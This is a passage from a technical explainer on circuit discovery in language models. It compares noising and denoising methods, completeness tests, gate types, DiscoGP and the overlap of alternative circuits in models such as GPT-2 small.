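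We also can't tell from the tie how much interactions lower either method's score, because nobody knows the best possible score. Both methods could miss the same redundant heads. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3, the default training ends with sets of one head, which makes the result more like a single-ablation ranking. On Llama, where the default beats all the baselines, the smallest sets have seven heads. This is consistent with larger sets revealing more, but the models differ in many other ways.

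A more direct test compares training JuntaLearner on single heads throughout with training it on shrinking sets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their runs, and it predicted that shrinking sets would do better on all three measures in all three models. They consider this the clearest sign that sets matter. But each of the nine predicted gains was smaller than its own margin of uncertainty (one standard deviation), and the nine are not independent, so the size of the advantage is uncertain even though its direction is consistent.

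Sets might help in the cells where scores are lowest. On specificity, the default setting scored 0.21 in its worst cell and signed exact ablation scored 0.12 in its worst, a much wider gap than the one between their averages. On the *MIB* benchmark, where exact noising did badly on the Mary and John task in two of the larger models, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat exact single-component ablation on all three measures. Interactions may therefore cause serious errors on a few tasks and almost none on the rest, in which case an average over fifteen cells would show only a small difference.

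## Circuits that reproduce the behaviour but leave components out

In the six-component model, the circuit of A, C and D scores 8, the same as the intact model, but it leaves out B, which can perform the same function as A. The circuit is faithful but incomplete. Anyone who relied on it would expect removing A to lower the score by 4 points, but removing A from the full model does not change the score.

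When either of two components is enough to reproduce the behaviour, a search that penalises circuit size tends to keep only one of them. The better a method is at finding small faithful circuits, the more reliably it leaves out redundant components.

### Two tests of completeness

Wang and colleagues proposed a test based on matched removals. A circuit is complete if it and the full model respond alike when an experimenter removes the same components from both. Let K be the circuit, N the set of all components and V the score above that of a fully ablated model. For any part Q of the circuit:

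incompleteness(K, Q) = |V(K∖Q) − V(N∖Q)|

For a complete circuit, this gap is close to zero for every Q.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, use a simpler complement test. They remove the whole circuit and measure how well the rest of the model, its complement, does the task. If the circuit is complete, the complement should do no better than chance. The table shows the results of both tests on three circuits from the six-component model.

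| Circuit | Faithfulness | Largest gap under matched removal | Score of the complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | 1 | 4 (for example, after removing A) | 4 |
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 4 (for example, with nothing removed) | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both tests detect that B is missing from the first circuit. The complement test doesn't detect that D is missing from the second, because D has no effect once C is removed. Researchers therefore also need to check faithfulness. Neither test detects that E and F are missing from the last circuit, because their effects cancel.

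When Q is the whole circuit, the matched-removal formula compares an empty circuit with the complement. The complement test is therefore only one of the many comparisons that matched removal requires, and a faithful circuit can pass it and fail others. Suppose a model scores 4 when component P is present with either A or B, and 0 otherwise. The circuit of A and P scores the full 4, and its complement, B, scores 0 without P. But removing only A takes the circuit to 0 and leaves the full model at 4, because B acts as a backup for A. The complement test doesn't detect this backup because B needs P, which is inside the circuit.

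GPT-2 small probably contains such cases. Chen and colleagues traced the connections for the Mary and John task and found that the backup name movers receive input from several S-inhibition heads. Removing a circuit that contains the S-inhibition heads would therefore weaken the backups even if the backups were not part of the circuit.

Matched removal takes much more compute, since a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible subsets. Researchers have to sample them, and the results are unstable. Across five runs of ACDC, Chen and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.6 with 5 sampled subsets and 0.6 with 30, compared with 0.13 for the complement test. They prefer the complement test because its results vary less, although it can still miss a backup.

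Random sampling also tends to miss the most informative removals. Chen and colleagues sampled subsets of two to five components. A random set of five heads from the Mary and John circuit would include all three name movers only about once in 260 draws. Removing a group with a known role is more efficient, as Gong and colleagues did with the name movers when they found that conditional co-ablation roughly halved a circuit's incompleteness.

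### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues attribute incompleteness to how a component combines its inputs. In the six-component model, C and D feed an AND gate, which affects the output only when all its inputs are present. A and B feed an OR gate, for which any one input is enough. E and F behave like inputs to an ADDER gate, where each input contributes its own share.

As in the six-component model, noising misses inputs that can replace each other, and denoising misses inputs that depend on each other. Chen and colleagues work out which inputs each family of methods should recover from a gate that feeds the output directly. Every family recovers all the inputs of an ADDER gate.

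| Method | Direction | AND inputs recovered | OR inputs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search or learned mask | Noising | All | One |
| Gradient estimate | Noising | All | None |
| Greedy search or learned mask | Denoising | One | All |
| Gradient estimate | Denoising | None | All |

The best possible learned mask keeps exactly one input to an OR gate, because a mask that keeps none can't be faithful and one that keeps two includes an unnecessary edge. Training doesn't always find this mask. In the earlier example, training from a poor starting point removed both C and D.

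Chen and colleagues also checked the table on a one-layer transformer in which two heads each output 1. If x is the sum of the two outputs, ReLU(x − 1) acts as an AND gate and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) acts as an OR gate, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. With both heads present, x is 2, where the OR function is flat, so a gradient estimate scores both heads zero.

The gates also show why faithfulness and the complement test favour different small circuits. The smallest faithful circuit has every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest circuit that passes the complement test has every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate. A circuit that has to be faithful and also pass the complement test needs every input to all three kinds of gate.

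#### Combining noising and denoising

Chen and colleagues run each method in both directions to recover both kinds of gate. Their version of ACDC adds the rises in KL divergence from the two runs and compares the total with the threshold. For EAP, they add the two gradient estimates, much as Hanna and colleagues averaged gradients from the original and counterfactual prompts. For Edge Pruning, they train one mask in each direction and average the results. In the six-component model, adding the absolute effects gives A, B, C and D a total of 4 each, and E and F a total of 2 each. The top four components then form a circuit that passes both completeness tests.

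They tried this in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, the later-year task and an agreement task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. For all three methods, removing the combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The difference was largest for EAP, which is consistent with the idea that EAP misses OR gates entirely. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits and more faithful than those found by denoising alone.

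Combined circuits also varied less across 30 random seeds. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the Mary and John task, the average number of edges on which two circuits differed fell by 90 for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. A fall of 90 means that two circuits shared about 45 more edges, a modest gain for circuits of this size.

#### What the gate labels miss

The combined method also labels each edge as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, or an ADDER gate if both do. Chen and colleagues checked these labels by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates.

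The labels also matched the known roles of heads on the Mary and John task. AND gates usually joined heads with different jobs, such as a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head feeding an induction head. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same job, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

But the labels depend on how many edges each direction keeps. If noising keeps more edges than denoising, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the two circuits at similar sizes. If the sizes are exactly equal, the number of AND edges must equal the number of OR edges whatever the model, so the relative numbers of these two gates are weak evidence about the model.

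Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can't identify an XOR gate, which is active only when exactly one of two inputs is present. Removing one input when both are present changes the gate's output, and so does restoring one when both are absent. Both inputs would therefore count as additive under the rule.

Interactions of intermediate strength cause a similar problem. With the top 26 heads in GPT-2 small kept in each direction, the rule would classify the name mover head L9H9 as additive, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that interaction cancels most of its pure effect.

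A positive interaction between two heads can mean that a backup is missing from the circuit or that a harmful head depends on a useful one, so measuring the interaction directly doesn't settle which relation they have either. A and B interact positively because B can replace A. S-inhibition heads and negative name movers also interact positively in GPT-2 small, but neither replaces the other. The negative name movers do less harm once an S-inhibition head is removed. These measurements are for whole heads, while the gates are on edges, but an edge can carry a harmful signal too.

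### Choosing a circuit so that its complement fails

DiscoGP, the method that Yu and colleagues introduced in a paper later retitled *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, builds the complement test into mask training. Each training step evaluates the circuit and also the model with the mask reversed. The loss has three terms:

loss = L_faith + λ_c × L_complete + λ_s × L_sparse

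L_faith rises when the circuit gives a low probability to the full model's answer, and L_sparse rises with the size of the circuit. For a task with k possible answers:

L_complete = −(1/k) Σ log p(answer j), using the complement's probabilities

This term is lowest when the complement gives every answer the same probability. With two names, it is 0.69 if the complement splits evenly and 1.97 if it gives 98% to "Mary". Training changes only the mask, not the model's weights, so the complement can fail only because the components it needs are in the circuit.

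Penalising the complement's score can make redundant components worth including. In a simplified version, the objective is the circuit's score, minus 2 per component, minus λ_c times the complement's score. Adding B to the circuit of A, C and D incurs a penalty of 2 but lowers the complement's score by 4, so it raises the objective if λ_c is above 0.5.

Yu and colleagues tested DiscoGP on GPT-2 small and set everything they removed to zero. The table compares DiscoGP with ACDC on two tasks where guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time.

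| Task | Method | Circuit's accuracy | Complement's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | ACDC | 85.2% | 54.6% |
| Agreement | DiscoGP, edges only | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Agreement | DiscoGP, edges and weights | 98.0% | 26.0% |
| Mary and John | ACDC | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| Mary and John | DiscoGP, edges only | 100% | 57.5% |
| Mary and John | DiscoGP, edges and weights | 100% | 49.2% |

DiscoGP's circuits are much more accurate on the Mary and John task, but they aren't clearly more complete. ACDC's complement already performed at chance, and the complement left by the edges-only version of DiscoGP did slightly better. On agreement, DiscoGP lowered the complement's accuracy to well below chance (50%), so the complement still carries information about the right form.

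The methods also differ in how they search and ablate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the completeness loss. ACDC selects edges by patching in counterfactual activations, but the evaluation zeroes the removed edges. Yu and colleagues consider zero ablation the stricter test because patched activations can leave information behind. They found an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between original and counterfactual activations on the Mary and John task. But two almost parallel vectors can still differ in the direction that identifies the name.

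### Circuits that barely overlap

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues used DiscoGP to look for alternative circuits by penalising each edge that an earlier circuit contained. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each reached 100% accuracy with all other edges set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appeared in either. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, roughly half as many. On eight other tasks, the overlap ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%.

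Both circuits also passed the complement test, with complement accuracies of about 46%. The first circuit therefore counted as complete, even though removing it leaves in place 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in the second circuit, which is also sufficient. Either some of the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, like P in the earlier example, or other edges in the complement push the model towards the wrong name.

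Other methods also returned different circuits after changes that shouldn't matter:

- ACDC's circuits changed when the search visited the heads within each layer in a different order. Its circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every run.
- EAP's circuits changed when the prompts used different names in the same sentences.
- Edge Pruning's circuits changed with the random seed. The lowest overlap between two runs was 6.4% when training rewarded only the right answer, but 34% when training matched the full model's output distribution.

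### A fault of the search or a fact about the model

The best argument that the model itself has many circuits for a behaviour is that different methods find them on many tasks, and each circuit can do the task alone. Training doesn't reward a language model for keeping a behaviour in one place. In the simple case of A and B, two faithful circuits exist, and a better search would not show that one of them is the real one.

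Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue mathematically that many different sets of edges will produce nearly the same result if edge contributions add approximately linearly and the correct answer wins by a clear margin. Suppose 20 components each add 1 point to the logit difference. Any 10 of them are enough to produce the right name, so there are 184,756 circuits of that size, and the 10 components left out of any one circuit form another.

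This example contains no backups and no interactions, so the existence of many accurate circuits doesn't prove that a model is redundant in the sense of A and B. Each circuit of 10 components reproduces the model's choice but only half its logit difference. The example also can't fully explain the GPT-2 results, because the complement of any such circuit would still choose the right name.

The best argument for blaming the search is that its criterion for accepting a circuit is too weak. Accuracy requires only that the circuit score the right name above the wrong one, and Edge Pruning's circuits agreed with each other much more when they had to match the full output distribution. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* attributes that agreement to edges that preserve the overall output but aren't specific to the task. Even so, circuits can differ more when they have to reproduce less of the model's behaviour.

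The overlap between many runs also understates what the circuits have in common, because adding runs can only lower the number of shared edges or leave it unchanged. Across 20 runs with the overlap penalty, the circuits averaged about 930 edges, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all. The 11 shared edges were over 90% accurate by themselves, so the circuits shared a small core that could do most of the task, along with hundreds of edges that varied.

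An exhaustive search within this core found a circuit of three edges with 86.7% accuracy. The edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of L10H7 (which determines what the head copies, not where it attends), and from L10H7 to the output. L10H7 is the negative name mover, which suppresses the correct name in the intact model. With nothing to direct its attention, it would probably attend evenly to all positions and suppress "John" more than "Mary" because "John" appears twice. This would explain the accuracy, but it hasn't been tested, and the intact model does the task differently.

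Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The paper emphasises that no single edge is indispensable, and it also reports good circuits that avoid all three edges if each order of the two names is treated as a separate task. But on the combined task the full model needs at least two of the three edges, and ranking edges by the accuracy lost when each is removed alone would not reveal this. The result needs replication because the extra loss from removing a second edge is surprisingly large in one case. Once L10H7's edge to the output is gone, cutting its value input can affect the output only through the MLP block in its own layer and the components of the last layer.

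Group removals of name movers and backups show redundancy in GPT-2 small without relying on any search. The low overlaps between circuits are much weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. If the two circuits produced the answer independently, removing one should have left the other working, but accuracy fell to chance.

### Whether removal damages other tasks

A circuit can pass the complement test merely because it contains a component that every behaviour depends on, such as an early MLP block. Even if the circuit contains nothing else, its complement will fail at every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested for this in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic, the Mary and John task and science questions.

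They scored the components on each of 1,000 prompts per task, kept the top 10% for each prompt, and built the task's circuit from those kept for at least half the prompts. They did this separately for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for individual MLP neurons, using EAP-IG and a second gradient-based method, relevance patching (RelP).

To measure necessity, Li and Subramani set the circuit to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing a random set of the same size and mix of component types. Removing a circuit of whole components usually did more damage than removing the random set, though the effect was small for Boolean logic. They then compared the damage to a task from removing its own circuit with the average damage from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

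| Units in the circuit | Method | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 percentage points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 percentage points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 percentage points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 percentage points |

Removing a task's own heads and MLP blocks therefore hurt performance on that task barely more than removing another task's. This may partly be a floor effect. If removing either circuit leaves the model unable to do anything, performance will drop equally even if removing fewer components would have distinguished the tasks.

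The circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks also overlapped heavily, with two circuits sharing on average 56% of the components found in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23%, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. This may explain why Vaidyanathan and colleagues found much more specific circuits when they considered only attention heads, although their methods and measure of specificity also differed.

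Neuron circuits were more specific but varied from prompt to prompt. Typically, the neurons in a task's circuit made up only about 4% of the neurons selected for a single prompt, compared with 78% to 89% for whole components. The Mary and John task didn't show the gain in specificity, since removing its neuron circuit didn't affect accuracy at all. This fits the evidence that attention heads perform much of the computation for this task.

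Shared components didn't account for every result. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, removing the components outside the shared core did about as much damage to other tasks as to the task whose circuit they came from.

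### Which set suits which purpose

The purpose of a study determines which components its circuit needs. The table gives the answers for the six-component model.

| Purpose | Components needed | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Show one way to produce the behaviour | A or B, with C and D | Faithfulness |
| Explain normal operation | All six | Each component's contribution in the intact model |
| Predict the result of damage | All six, with their interactions | Matched removals |
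| Remove the behaviour | A and B, with C or D | Complement test, plus damage to other tasks |

An explanation of normal operation should include A and B, because both are active, and E, even though it lowers the score. If B were dormant until A failed, the explanation could leave B out, but a prediction about damage would still need it, because B would determine what happens when A fails. A circuit of A, B, C and D would predict the effect of removing any of its own members, but not of removing E or F.

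To remove a behaviour, a researcher has to disable every alternative route, but removing one component from a chain is enough to break it. Removing A, B and C takes the score to zero, even though D remains. Removing the smallest faithful circuit, which is A, C and D, would leave B supplying half the score. If C or D also serves other tasks, the researcher should remove whichever one does less damage to those tasks when removed.
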